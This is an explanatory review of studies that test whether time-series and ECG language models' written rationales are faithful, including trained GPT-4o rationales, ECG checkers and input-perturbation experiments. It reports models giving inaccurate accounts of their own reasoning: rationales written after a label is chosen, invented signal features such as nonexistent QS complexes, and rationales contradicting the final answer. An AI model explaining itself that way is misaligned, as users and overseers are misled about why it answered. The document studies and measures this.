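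Two of MotionTeller's authors checked 30 of GPT-4o's summaries against the hourly data and gave them average scores of 28.3 and 28.6 out of 30. This check of the source is useful, but it was small and the checkers had an interest in the result. MotionTeller's scores, a BERTScore of 0.924 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.722, measure how closely it reproduces GPT-4o's summaries. GPT-4o scored 0.906 and 0.645 using the minute-level readings without any training on the task, so a large part of the BERTScore reflects the general style of such summaries. Rosenblattl and colleagues object to this kind of evaluation in general, arguing that when a language model writes the reference captions, a high score partly shows how well another model has copied it.

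### Rationales written for a known answer

OpenTSLM's training text also gives reasons. Langer and colleagues made three datasets that pair recordings with rationales. HAR-CoT has about 68,500 training examples, each with 2.56 seconds of three-axis acceleration labeled with one of eight activities. Sleep-CoT has about 7,400, each with 30 seconds of single-channel brain activity labeled with a sleep stage. ECG-QA-CoT has about 159,300, each with a ten-second, 12-lead ECG and a question about it.

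GPT-4o wrote the rationales, and the paper's appendix gives its instructions in full. GPT-4o received a plot of the recording but not the numerical readings, along with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an instruction to finish with the correct one. For ECGs, it also received the question and some details about the patient and the recording.

The prompts also required GPT-4o to write as if it were working out the answer. For the activity data, it had to "analyze as if you do not yet know which class is correct" and avoid naming either activity until the last sentence. For the sleep and ECG data, it was told never to express uncertainty. So these rationales read like an investigation, with observations first and a confident conclusion at the end, because the prompts required this.

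GPT-4o also depended on being told the answer. When Langer and colleagues gave it plots and asked it to choose among all the labels by itself, its macro-F1 was 10.83 out of 100 on activities and 4.82 on sleep stages. Choosing between two answers would have been easier, so these figures don't show exactly how well it understood the plots it was explaining. Langer and colleagues list its poor reading of plots as a limitation and expect curated rationales to be better. They reviewed some of GPT-4o's text by hand but don't report how many rationales they checked or how many were wrong.

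The choice of wrong answers is another problem. For each activity, Langer and colleagues picked the wrong answer from a list of dissimilar activities. A recording of walking upstairs was paired with sitting, lying, standing, biking or running, but never with level walking or walking downstairs. This seems more likely to have made the task easier, though they write that it made the task challenging.

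It also changes which reasons are good. In the earlier hypothetical example, regular peaks appeared in 90% of both stair and level-walking recordings, so they didn't help to tell the two apart. If they appear in only 1% of sitting recordings, they favour stairs over sitting by 90 to 1, and GPT-4o could reasonably cite them. OpenTSLM has to choose among all eight activities, but it learned to explain "walking upstairs" from rationales written without having to distinguish stairs from level walking. If the stair sentence about regular peaks came from a model trained this way, the training data would be enough to explain why it cites a feature that both kinds of walking share.

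### Why writing the reasons first does not settle the matter

GPT-4o wrote these training rationales when the answer was already set, so each one is a post-hoc argument that a given label fits a plot. The rationales don't record how GPT-4o reached a decision, because it had no decision to make. They also can't describe how OpenTSLM reaches its answers, because GPT-4o had no information about how OpenTSLM works.

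After training, OpenTSLM writes its rationale before the label, so one might think that the problem has gone away. To see why it hasn't, consider what the model learns to reproduce. Let *X* be a recording, *a* a label and *r* a rationale. In the training data, the probability of finding a particular label and rationale with a recording like *X* is

P(*a* | *X*) × Q(*r* | *X*, *a*)

where P(*a* | *X*) is how often such recordings have that label, and Q is the probability that GPT-4o writes *r* when given the plot and the label. A model that had learned this perfectly would write the rationale *r* with probability

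P(*r* | *X*) = Σ P(*a* | *X*) × Q(*r* | *X*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the labels. This is exactly the result of choosing a label first and then writing a defence of it. Suppose that 80% of recordings like the one in the stair example are of people walking upstairs and 20% are of people walking on level ground. A perfect imitator would begin a defence of "walking upstairs" 80% of the time and a defence of "walking" 20% of the time. The label would come last on the page, but the model could have selected it before writing the first word.

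A real model might instead detect the peaks, write about them and then use what it has written to choose the label. Training doesn't favor either process if both produce the same text. The origin of the rationales removes a reason for assuming that OpenTSLM's explanations are faithful, but it doesn't prove that they are unfaithful. Only experiments on the trained model can show which process it uses.

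Researchers have studied the same possibility in text-only models. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists two main reasons why written reasoning is unfaithful: post-hoc reasoning, and steps that don't really connect to the question or the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) cites earlier evidence that on some reasoning tasks, the answer is fixed before the model writes its first step. Neither paper is about sensor data, but both concern models that write their reasoning before their answer, as OpenTSLM does.

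Generating rationales from known answers is also common outside sensor research, where it is called reverse chain-of-thought generation. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns about explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers". Developers still have an understandable reason to use the method, because if GPT-4o had explained its own guesses about the plots, the rationales would have led to a great many wrong labels. *TRACE-TS* offers a possible compromise by giving the model that writes the explanations a map of the evidence that a separate classifier relied on.

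In one of OpenTSLM's published examples, the model's answer clearly doesn't follow from its rationale. The question is whether the duration of the P wave, the part of an ECG produced by the heart's upper chambers, is above or within the normal range. In its rationale, the model concludes that the duration is within the normal range, which is one of the available answers. But it answers "none", and the paper marks this as correct. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

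### What the cardiologists could and could not find

Langer and colleagues drew two examples at random from each of 42 question types, 84 in all, and asked five cardiologists to review their best ECG model's rationales. At least two cardiologists reviewed each example. They rated on a three-point scale whether the model had identified the relevant features of the ECG, whether it had connected them properly to its answer, and whether it had taken the patient's background and the recording conditions into account.

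The model gave a correct or partly correct interpretation in 92.9% of cases. Fully positive ratings were less common, at 65.5% for identifying features and 62.5% for the reasoning. Some reviewers consistently gave higher ratings than others. Reviewers disagreed most often about the reasoning, though usually by one step on the scale.

The highest score, 85.1%, was for using the patient's background. This part also depends least on the ECG, because the prompt gives the background as text. In all four ECG examples printed in the paper, the prompt mentions a pacemaker and the same list of recording problems, and every rationale repeats some of these details, which a model could do without using the signal.

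In a review like this, a cardiologist can see when a rationale calls an irregular rhythm regular or cites a feature that is irrelevant to the question. The study is better evidence than a score from another language model would be, and it supports the claim that many of the rationales are medically reasonable. Later audits of OpenTSLM's ECG reasoning examined its statements more closely.

But a cardiologist's approval does not show what caused the answer. Suppose the model correctly answers a question about extra heartbeats because the typed background includes "extra beats detected during recording". If its rationale cites an early beat that is visible in the trace, a cardiologist should approve it on all three questions. The same model might miss the extra beats in the next patient, whose background doesn't include that note.

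The model's accuracy is another reason for caution. It answered 46% of the full set of test questions correctly, but the cardiologists rated about twice that share of rationales as at least partly correct. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the reviewed sample had a different mix of question types. Still, the reviewers probably gave some credit to rationales that ended in wrong answers, which would be reasonable if they were judging the quality of the text.

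The result would have been easier to interpret if Langer and colleagues had mixed in, as a control, rationales written for other patients with the same question and answer. If cardiologists had rated the controls almost as highly, that would suggest the original rationales contain mostly general statements about the condition. Much lower ratings for the controls would show that the originals describe the particular ECG. Even with this control, the review would still test grounding rather than faithfulness.

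### Questions to ask of any such paper

A paper's methods section or appendix contains most of what a reader needs to know about the source of the training text. The sources for SensorLM and OpenTSLM differ in nearly every respect.

| Question | SensorLM | OpenTSLM |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what wrote the training text? | A program with sentence templates | GPT-4o |
| What information did the writer have? | Features for each minute, and a record of activities, sleep and moods | A plot and two possible answers, plus the question and background for ECGs |
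| Did the writer have the correct answer? | Semantic captions repeat the recorded activity but give no reasons for it | Yes, in all three datasets |
| Can the text affect the model's label? | No, the model compares vectors and writes no text | Possibly, because the model writes the rationale first |
| How did the researchers test the text? | By matching captions to days and comparing them with computed captions | By asking cardiologists to review 84 ECG rationales |
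| What do those tests support? | The captions usually match the data | Many of the ECG rationales are medically reasonable |

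## Checking each statement against the recorded data

Anyone with the recording can check an explanation's statements about it without access to the model. They split the explanation into separate statements, measure the recording to see whether each one is true, and then judge whether the conclusion follows from them.

### From sentences to measurements

The stair sentence contains at least four statements: there are vertical peaks, they are regular, they come about twice a second, and the push-off is strong. The tester has to turn each into a measurement. To measure the peaks, the tester works out which direction was vertical, since a watch's axes turn with the wrist, and sets a minimum height so that small jitters don't count. Eight peaks in four seconds then confirm the rate. "Regular" might mean that the gaps between peaks vary by less than 10%. That limit is arbitrary, so the tester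 should choose it before looking at any explanations.

A checker needs a third label for statements that the recording can neither confirm nor contradict, such as a mention of the foot's "push-off" when the sensor was on the wrist. Without that label, a tester who counted only contradictions would favor vague text. No recording could contradict "the movement is consistent with climbing", so that sentence would rate better than a specific one with a small mistake.

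Even if all four statements are true, they may also fit level walking. A tester can separately judge whether the statements support the label by assuming they are true. Keeping the two checks separate helps show what to repair. A model that misreads signals may need a better encoder, while one that draws bad conclusions from correct readings needs to learn more about stairs.

### What the result shows about the model

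An explanation may be unfaithful even if every statement in it matches the recorded data, because a model that relied on the tilt of the forearm could still describe the peaks correctly.

A failed check is more informative, but it does not show why the model chose its label. If the explanation cites regular peaks and the recording has none, peaks in the recording cannot have caused the answer. But the encoder may have produced the tokens it usually produces for regular peaks, and the language part may have chosen "walking upstairs" because of those tokens. The explanation would then be false about the recording but correct about what influenced the model. Alternatively, the model may have chosen the label for some other reason and mentioned peaks because explanations for climbing stairs usually mention them. In either case, the reader should not accept the label on the basis of the peaks.

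### An automatic checker for heart recordings

ECGs suit this kind of checking because cardiologists have named the parts of a heartbeat and set numerical limits for many findings. Each beat normally has a small P wave, a sharp QRS complex and a rounded T wave. The PR interval, for example, is the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and cardiologists call it "prolonged" if it is over 200 milliseconds.

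*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) presents ECG_ReasonEval, a checker that scores perception and deduction separately. For perception, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 lists the findings in a reasoning trace, then writes and runs code to test each one against the ECG. If the trace mentions irregular gaps between heartbeats, the code has to find the beats, measure the gaps and check whether they vary enough to count as irregular. A separate network marks where each wave begins and ends, which is the hardest part of the measurement. The only possible labels for a finding are true and false.

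For deduction, the system removes the diagnosis from the trace and searches a database of diagnostic criteria for the entries closest in meaning to the remaining text. The criteria come from four medical reference sources, including Wikipedia. The score is

Precision@*k* = (number of the *k* closest entries that have the correct diagnosis) / *k*

If the correct diagnosis is atrial fibrillation and four of the five closest entries describe it, the score is 0.8. To test this part, three physicians wrote their own criteria for each diagnosis. The closest entry had the right diagnosis about 80% of the time.

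Xu and colleagues tested the perception part with cardiologists' reports on 1,000 ECGs, using a tenth of them to tune the system and the rest to measure its performance. The checker verified 83.0% of the cardiologists' findings, but it verified every finding in only 66.9% of the reports.

These two figures measure different things, as three invented traces about stair climbing show:

| Trace | Statements | Verified | Fully verified? |
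|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | No |
| B | 4 | 3 | No |
| C | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The checker verifies 8 of the 10 statements (80%), but only one of the three traces in full (33%). If trace *i* has *n*ᵢ statements and *v*ᵢ of them pass, the share of verified statements is Σ*v*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ, and the share of fully verified traces is the fraction of traces with *v*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ. The second measure favours short traces. If each statement had a 60% chance of passing, independently of the others, a trace with one statement would pass 60% of the time and a trace with five statements only 8%.

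Physicians reviewed the cardiologists' reports that failed the check in the tuning set and attributed 63% of the failures to the checker's network for marking the waves. Some of the disagreements were tiny, such as a QRS complex of 121 milliseconds against a limit of 120. In 17% of the failures, the physicians agreed with the code rather than the cardiologist. For instance, one report mentioned a short PR interval that looked normal to the physicians.

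Xu and colleagues also reversed the descriptions in the reports, changing "elevation" to "depression" or "wide" to "narrow". The checker still passed 12.4% of these reports in full. A report fails if the checker rejects even one finding, so the checker may accept more than 12.4% of individual false findings. For example, if a report contained two false findings and the checker accepted each 35% of the time, about 12% of such reports would pass.

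### How the models did

Xu and colleagues then checked the traces of four models on four diagnostic tasks, giving Claude the ECGs both as numbers and as plots. QoQ-Med, like OpenTSLM, is trained to read ECGs directly. The ranges cover the four tasks.

| Model and input | Findings verified | Traces fully verified | Deduction (Precision@5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 52–62% | 7–30% | 0.07–0.21 | 1–15% |
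| QoQ-Med | 46–69% | 0–25% | 0.08–0.19 | 8–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% | 0.09–0.22 | 14–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plots | 52–59% | 3–6% | 0.20–0.25 | 20–22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plots | 63–67% | 15–16% | 0.27–0.48 | 28–39% |

In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, the checker fully verified at most 16% of traces. That is far below the 66.9% for cardiologists' reports and close to the 12.4% for reversed reports, though traces and reports may contain different numbers of findings. The general-purpose models now have successors, which may read ECGs better.

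Counting whole traces affects these results too. On questions about the form of the ECG waves, the checker verified almost the same share of findings from OpenTSLM (60%) and QoQ-Med (59%). But it fully verified 30% of OpenTSLM's traces and only 3% of QoQ-Med's, so the whole-trace figures alone would suggest that OpenTSLM describes ECGs ten times as well. OpenTSLM may have written shorter traces, or its errors may have been concentrated in fewer of them.

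OpenTSLM's share of verified findings is also fairly close to the result of Langer and colleagues' review, in which 65.5% of the cardiologists' ratings for identifying features were fully positive. The two studies used different questions and measures, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the low rate for complete traces need not contradict the more favourable review.

### Did the models choose the label first?

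Working from plots, Claude scored higher on deduction than OpenTSLM, but the checker fully verified few of its traces. Xu and colleagues infer that Claude picks a label first and then invents signal features to support it. In their example, Claude's text first gives a correct diagnosis of a heart attack and then cites "deep QS complexes", an abnormal wave shape that does not appear in the ECG.

The best evidence for their view is that Claude wrote the explanation after the diagnosis, so the explanation can't have caused it. But Claude could have misread the plot before it wrote anything and based the diagnosis on complexes that weren't there. The explanation would then describe a real influence on the answer, and the diagnosis would be right by luck or because of other features.

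The deduction scores are weak evidence for either account because they partly reflect whether the diagnosis was correct. They compare the trace with criteria for the correct diagnosis, whatever diagnosis the model gave. Suppose a model misreads a regular rhythm as irregular and concludes that the patient has atrial fibrillation. The inference is reasonable, but the trace best matches the criteria for a disease the patient doesn't have, so the deduction score is low. A model that guesses the right disease and recites its textbook features scores well.

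Xu and colleagues report that final accuracy has a correlation of 0.70 with deduction and 0.18 with perception. They take the low correlation for perception to mean that a model can classify well without reading the signal correctly. But the paper's published rates reproduce these correlations only when Gemini's four results are left out. With all 20 results, the correlations are about 0.88 for deduction and 0.50 for perception. The correlation for deduction is high partly because of how the deduction score works.

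Even a reliable correlation across models and tasks would not show whether a particular model is right more often on the ECGs it describes correctly, which matters more for the claim that the model ignores what it describes. Claude and OpenTSLM also differ little when scored on individual findings, at 52–59% and 52–62% respectively. So the label-first account fits the example, but the scores would look much the same if Claude had misread the plots.

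*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because the model has to give its diagnosis before any reasoning. The benchmark has over 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each diagnosis in the sampling plan. After answering a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis, the model has to choose a relevant criterion, decide whether the ECG meets it, locate the evidence in the signal, and decide whether this is enough for a diagnosis. It repeats these steps for each finding that the diagnosis requires. Software produced the correct answers by measuring the ECGs, and physicians checked a sample of 147 cases.

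ECG-R1-RL, a model trained on ECGs, answered the opening question correctly in 85.9% of the cases from one dataset but completed every step correctly in only 6.4%. No model did so in more than about 7%. Most could choose a relevant criterion but failed to find or locate the evidence in the signal. When Oh and colleagues supplied all the correct findings, the larger version of Hulu-Med, a medical model, went from 57.1% to 99.3% on the diagnosis, so it could interpret the findings but could not extract them from the ECG.

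These results show that a model can often get the label right even when it can't identify the evidence when questioned. That makes the label-first account more believable, but the network may still have used the right evidence in a form it couldn't report, as people recognise faces they can't describe. Some of the failures also came from the answer format. With the correct findings supplied, ECG-R1-RL was right about 90% of the time when it had to answer yes or no, but only about 23% of the time when it could also reply that it needed further findings. To tell invention from misreading, researchers would have to change features in the ECG and see whether the diagnosis changes.

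### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

Outside cardiology, *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) audits the rationales of two systems that answer questions about time series. TimeOmni-1 receives the series as typed numbers, while TimeOmni-VL receives it as an image. The 2,600 questions cover fields such as energy, finance, healthcare and industry, so the results concern time series in general. The researchers also altered the input to see how the answers changed, but they used the original series for the audit.

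A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, split each rationale into claims and compared them with the data, without being told the correct answer. It labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then judged each rationale as a whole. For factual grounding, it checked whether the data supported the stated premises. For inference validity, it checked whether the key steps followed from those premises, even if the premises were false. It also checked whether the rationale's conclusion matched the system's own final answer, right or wrong.

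| System | Claims supported | Grounding passed | Inference passed | Conclusion matched answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 49.4% | 2.1% | 27.3% | 64.0% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 50.1% | 11.2% | 34.3% | 92.2% |

The data supported 49.4% of the claims. The rest were not all false, since they include claims that the judge could not verify. Only 2.1% of rationales had support for every claim. The arithmetic of the three stair traces explains much of the gap between the two figures. If a rationale makes five claims and each has an even chance of support, all five will have support about 3% of the time.

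The inference test takes the premises as given, so it measures reasoning more cleanly than ECG_ReasonEval's deduction score. About two-thirds or more of the rationales failed it. One question was which of two series had the larger range. TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated ranges of 14 for series A and about 7.29 for series B, but concluded that B's was larger and gave B as its answer. A checker that tested only the numbers would have passed this rationale.

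Another question was about the size of a series' recurring peaks. TimeOmni-1 found the highest value, 3.2724, but gave its position as 72 instead of 100. It never checked whether the other peaks were similar. It then chose the correct option, A, in its rationale but gave B as its answer.

Unlike the other errors, this mismatch shows that a rationale isn't fully faithful. If the rationale argues for A and the answer is B, the stated argument can't be a full account of how the system chose its answer. This happened in 36% of TimeOmni-1's outputs. A match is much weaker evidence, because a rationale written to fit an answer would match it too. TimeOmni-VL's 92.2% match rate therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning led to the answer or was written to fit it, and its grounding rate was 11.2%.

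### Causes that no sensor recorded

Some statements go beyond anything the sensors could have recorded. A phone and a watch may show that a student slept badly and hardly moved, but not that an exam was the reason. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it epistemic overreach when an explanation implies more than the available data can justify. The student may well have been worried about an exam, but the model had no evidence of it.

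They audited 14,922 explanations of unusual days in the lives of US college students, using three datasets that combine sensor data with students' reports of their mood. For each student and measure, they calculated

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *x* is the day's value, *m* is the student's recent average and *s* is the standard deviation. A day was unusual if *z* was −1 or lower for activity, sleep or mood. This gave 829 cases. Three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, received daily summaries as text and explained each case six times, with three amounts of evidence and two prompts.

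These explanations are about the student's life. A formula had already identified the day as unusual, so the language model made no classification of its own that an explanation could describe faithfully. The audit measures only whether the recorded data support the text.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. Three are about unsupported causes, three about missing information, three about excessive confidence, four about the order and timing of events, and three about unsupported diagnoses or psychological states. The overreach score is the number of "yes" answers divided by 16.

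One student's data for 21 April 2013 showed almost no activity and 13.86 hours of sleep. Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason conclusively, but still offered interpretations. The judge marked five problems, for a score of 5/16 (about 0.31): an unsupported cause, an assumption about unrecorded circumstances, too much certainty, too broad a conclusion about the student, and an inferred health condition. GPT-5-nano scored 0 on a similar day for another student because it described the low activity and long sleep without proposing a cause.

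The score counts kinds of overreach, and one sentence can contain several. "Stress about deadlines kept her in bed" could count as an unsupported cause, an invented mechanism, an overconfident statement and an unsupported psychological state. A quarter of the questions are about timing errors, which the models almost never made, so a score of 0.31 means a higher rate of overreach on the remaining questions.

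With the more open prompt, the average scores in the three datasets were 0.168, 0.139 and 0.142, or between two and three marked items per explanation. Unsupported causes were the most common problem. These averages don't show how many explanations overreached, since a few serious cases could produce the same average as many mild ones.

### More evidence and stricter instructions

A model that knows more about a student's day might speculate less. The smallest set of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood. Larger sets added information such as phone use and calls, then location, academic calendars or deadlines. In one dataset, the average score under the open prompt stayed at about 0.17 however much evidence the model had. In the other two, it fell with more evidence, from 0.164 to 0.125 and from 0.165 to 0.102.

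Most of that fall came from Llama and Qwen. GPT-5-nano's scores did not fall, and in one dataset they rose from 0.193 to 0.215. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra details can make a story plausible without establishing the cause. A deadline in the calendar, for example, makes stress an easy explanation for a bad night, whether or not the student cared about the deadline.

Llama's score fell as low as 0.016 when it was given the most evidence. This could mean that the model stayed close to the data, as Zhu and colleagues think. But a small model might also fail to explain anything when its prompt gets longer, which would also lower the score. This kind of audit would be easier to interpret if it also recorded whether the response answered the question.

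In the stricter prompt, called "bounded", Zhu and colleagues told the models to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observations from interpretations and express uncertainty. This lowered the average scores by roughly 40%, to 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090. GPT-5-nano's scores fell by about 60% and Qwen's by 6% to 18%, while Llama's rose in a few conditions where they were already very low.

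The bounded prompt contains many of the same rules as the judge's questions, so some improvement was likely. The results show that models can partly follow these rules when told to. They may also understate how often ordinary prompts lead to overreach, because even the open prompt included reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty. All three models were small, so the figures don't show how often today's leading models overreach. Size alone may not explain the differences between models, since Llama was the smaller of the two models with published sizes and had the lowest scores.

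Some of the marked sentences may also not have been faults. The prompt asked what may have contributed to the day, and someone who asks that probably wants some possibilities. Zhu and colleagues reply that a hedged claim still needs evidence, so "may suggest stress" can be overreach if nothing in the data points to stress. This seems right when the text presents stress as a reading of the data, but too strict when the text clearly offers it as something for the user to consider. Scoring these two uses separately would make the results more useful.

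Checking text against data also misses errors in the data itself. In one published case, the data for a day of supposedly poor sleep listed 25.67 hours of sleep, which is impossible and probably reflects how the measurements were processed. An explanation that repeated this number would match the data the model received but be wrong about the student. None of the 16 questions covers whether the model detected that the data made no sense.

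Two of the study's authors independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed 75.0% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and their overall scores had a correlation of 0.817. The 75% figure does not allow for agreement by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each of the two people found overreach in 80% of the explanations, they would agree by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and κ would be only 0.22. If each found it in half of the explanations, κ would be 0.50. Either way, they disagreed about a good many individual explanations. Because the comparison was between two people, it does not show how often the language model's judgements would match theirs.

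### When language models do the judging

Language models did at least part of the checking in all of these studies, and how much to trust them depends heavily on what information they have. Oh and colleagues criticise the common practice of asking a judge to compare an explanation with a reference text that another language model wrote. Such a judge can assess whether the explanation is medically plausible, but not whether the ECG supports it.

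*ECG-LLM* (2026) still uses a language-model judge and reference reports to evaluate a model that writes free-text ECG diagnoses. If a reference accurately describes the same ECG, the judge can catch a report that gives the wrong rhythm, but it can't use the reference to check details that the reference leaves out.

Giving the judge the recording solves this problem only if the judge can read it. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 artificial time series. For each series, a program wrote a correct explanation, a partly correct one with altered numbers, and an incorrect one. Six language models tried to label each explanation accordingly. They were right 29% to 72% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. One of the weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 33% on four of the ten types of question, which is what it would get by giving every explanation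 the same label.

When the same models wrote explanations themselves, only 13% to 38% of the explanations were correct. Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. However, judging is easier to get right by guessing, because a model chooses from only three labels, while it is unlikely to guess the time and size of a change in a series. Written explanations also had to meet a demanding standard. One correctly described a series as becoming less variable but failed because it put the change at step 34 instead of 45 and gave no standard deviations.

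The wrong explanations were also wordy and cautious, with openings such as "A comprehensive review of the series suggests", while the correct ones were short and definite. A judge might therefore have picked out many of the wrong ones without reading the numbers. Running the test again with the series removed would show how much this mattered. The models used as judges were mostly small or old, so we can't infer from their low scores how well current leading models would judge.

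Chen and colleagues used a much stronger judge in their audit and compared its labels with a person's. The judge and the person agreed on 95.8% of 240 individual claims (kappa 0.920). On 100 whole rationales, they agreed 98.0% of the time about grounding and 89.0% of the time about whether the inference was valid. This is good evidence that the judge's labels were reasonable, though it apparently rests on one annotator. It gives less information about whether the judge missed claims when it split up the text.

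It is safer for a language model to check measurements by writing code than by reading hundreds of numbers, because other people can inspect the code, rerun it and dispute its thresholds. The results still depend on the quality of the model. When Xu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude 3 Haiku in their checker, the share of cardiologists' reports that it fully verified fell from 66.9% to 24.4%. An audit with the weaker checker would have counted many of the checker's mistakes as errors by the models under test.

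Researchers can measure such mistakes by including explanations whose quality they already know, as Xu and colleagues did with the cardiologists' reports and reversed versions of them. A tester could also pair each stair explanation with someone else's recording, a kind of control that the cardiologists' review lacked. If the judge approved most of these pairs, it might not be using the recordings at all.

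## Testing whether the answer depends on the signal and the cited evidence

Checking an explanation against the recording can show that the peaks it cites exist, but not that the model used them. To test whether it did, a tester has to change the recording and run the model again. It makes sense to first test whether the answer depends on the recording at all, because if it doesn't, it can't depend on the peaks.

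### Six ways to change the input

Chen and colleagues, who audited the rationales of TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL, also ran this kind of experiment on both systems. They included Time-MQA, which receives a series as typed numbers, and ChatTS, which uses an encoder. They asked all four systems the same 2,600 questions with the original series, and again after each of six changes to the series. The question, the answer options and their order stayed the same.

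| Change | What replaces the series | What would be left of the stair recording |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | The same values in random order | The range and average of the readings, but no steps |
| Flat | The average, repeated | The average on each axis |
| Noise | Random values with a similar average and spread | The average and the overall strength of the movement |
| Swap | A comparable series from another question | Someone else's movement |
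| Remove | Nothing | Only the text of the question |
| Zero | Zeros | Only the length |

Each change removes different information from the signal, so comparing the model's answers across changes can suggest what it relies on. If a stair model still answered "walking upstairs" after Flat, it could not be relying on the peaks, but it could still be relying on the tilt of the forearm, which affects the average acceleration on each axis.

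### Why similar totals can mislead

One task had 623 questions about patterns such as trends and cycles. This is the percentage that each system answered correctly, judged by the original answers:

| Series | ChatTS | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL | Time-MQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.91 | 60.51 | 58.35 | 55.06 |
| Remove | 59.23 | 52.81 | 58.91 | 43.98 |
| Swap | 59.07 | 52.01 | 56.02 | 52.65 |
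| Shuffle | 48.15 | 47.67 | 50.40 | 51.85 |
| Noise | 45.75 | 44.14 | 51.20 | 50.08 |
| Flat | 23.76 | 26.00 | 18.62 | 33.07 |
| Zero | 23.76 | 25.52 | 19.42 | 33.23 |

Removing the series changed 30.5% of ChatTS's answers but barely changed its accuracy, which was 59.91% with the series and 59.23% without it. About 14.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 12.8% from wrong to right, and the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. The first two kinds of change nearly cancelled out in the accuracy score, so the similar scores don't show that ChatTS ignored the series. Removing the series changed 48.0% of TimeOmni-VL's answers and raised its accuracy slightly.

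So the series affected which questions ChatTS got right, but hardly affected how many. The 30.5% may overstate how much ChatTS's answers depended on the series, because some of those answers might have changed after any small edit to the prompt.

Replacing the series with zeros lowered ChatTS's accuracy to 23.76%, which gives nearly the opposite impression. The drop is probably because a system that reads the zeros correctly will report no trend, which counts as wrong against the original answer. Someone who tried only one of these two changes could easily draw the wrong conclusion about ChatTS.

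Swapping in a series from another question helps show whether a model needs the right series or just any series. On 175 questions about which action to take, TimeOmni-VL scored 49.71% with the original series, 42.86% with a swapped one and 27.43% with none. Much of the loss after removal may therefore come from leaving out an input that the system normally receives. The swapped series also came from the same source and type of task, so it may often have pointed to the same answer.

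### Falling back on one answer

A system can still score respectably by giving every question the same answer. Chen and colleagues removed the series from questions that asked whether it contained an anomaly. Three of the systems then answered "normal" every time and scored 45.61%, while ChatTS answered "anomalous" every time and scored 54.39%. These scores equal the shares of normal and anomalous series in the test.

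ChatTS could no longer tell any two series apart, yet its score fell only to 54.39%, from 62.46% with the series. Only 8.8% of its answers changed, so it had already been calling about 91% of the series anomalous. A table of how often a model gives each answer would make this obvious.

Forecasts showed a similar fallback. Flattening the history reduced TimeOmni-1's error from 1.739 to 1.321 on a standard scale. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of its forecasts moved towards the average of the original history. The average is a safe guess for a hard-to-predict series, so the lower error doesn't mean that TimeOmni-1 understood the flattened series better.

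### When the changed input has a new correct answer

If the question is which of two series has the larger range, flattening both makes the ranges equal. A system that detects this gives a new answer, and a tester who still expects the old one will mark the new answer wrong.

Chen and colleagues therefore worked out new correct answers for 669 pairs of a question and a change, all involving comparisons between series. ChatTS scored 30.49% against the original answers and 68.01% against the new ones. Where the correct answer had changed, it gave the new answer 82.87% of the time and the old one 6.12%.

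Most of these cases came from Flat or Zero, where it is often easy to see that two series have become equal. Swap is harder because the system has to compare two new series that still vary. ChatTS gave the new correct answer in 67.16% of the Swap cases and the old one in 16.42%. It evidently uses the series for many comparisons, despite the results on patterns.

### Questions that don't need the recording

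Sometimes the questions are at fault. Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, set a condition for a fair question *Q* about a series *x* with correct answer *A*:

p(*A* | *x*, *Q*) ≫ p(*A* | *Q*)

If answering a question depends on the time series, the correct answer should be much more probable with the series than without it. In one study, GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions about single series, and four language models answered 78% to 92% of them correctly without seeing the series. Adding the series made almost no difference to their accuracy.

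They then had GPT-4 write questions about pairs of series and discarded almost half of them because GPT-3.5 could answer them without either series. On the remaining questions, most models fell to near the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4, which had the advantage of having written the questions, scored 51.3% without the series and 52.7% with them, while people scored 67.0%. The models are old, but a question that can be answered without the series is a poor test of whether any model uses them.

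Some models trained on sensor data do depend on the signal. In *LOTUS*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that chose the correct activity out of eight for 58.4% of recordings. Accuracy fell to 26.9% when they shuffled the patches of signal, 26.5% when they replaced the signal with noise and 32.2% when they replaced it with zeros. Random guessing would give 12.5%, and some of the remaining accuracy may come from the model defaulting to common activities.

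Evidence from heart recordings supports the same conclusion. In *ELF*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that altering the ECG substantially lowered the scores of one of their ECG-language models. In an informal check, *ECG-LLM* declined to give a diagnosis without a recording and wrote clinically incoherent text when given noise. Neither result shows which part of the ECG the model uses.

Do and colleagues filtered out one band of brain-wave frequencies at a time. Removing the slowest waves, called delta, lowered accuracy on sleep stages by 16.0 percentage points, while removing alpha waves lowered it by only 0.3. If the model cited alpha waves to explain an answer, there would be some reason to doubt that explanation.

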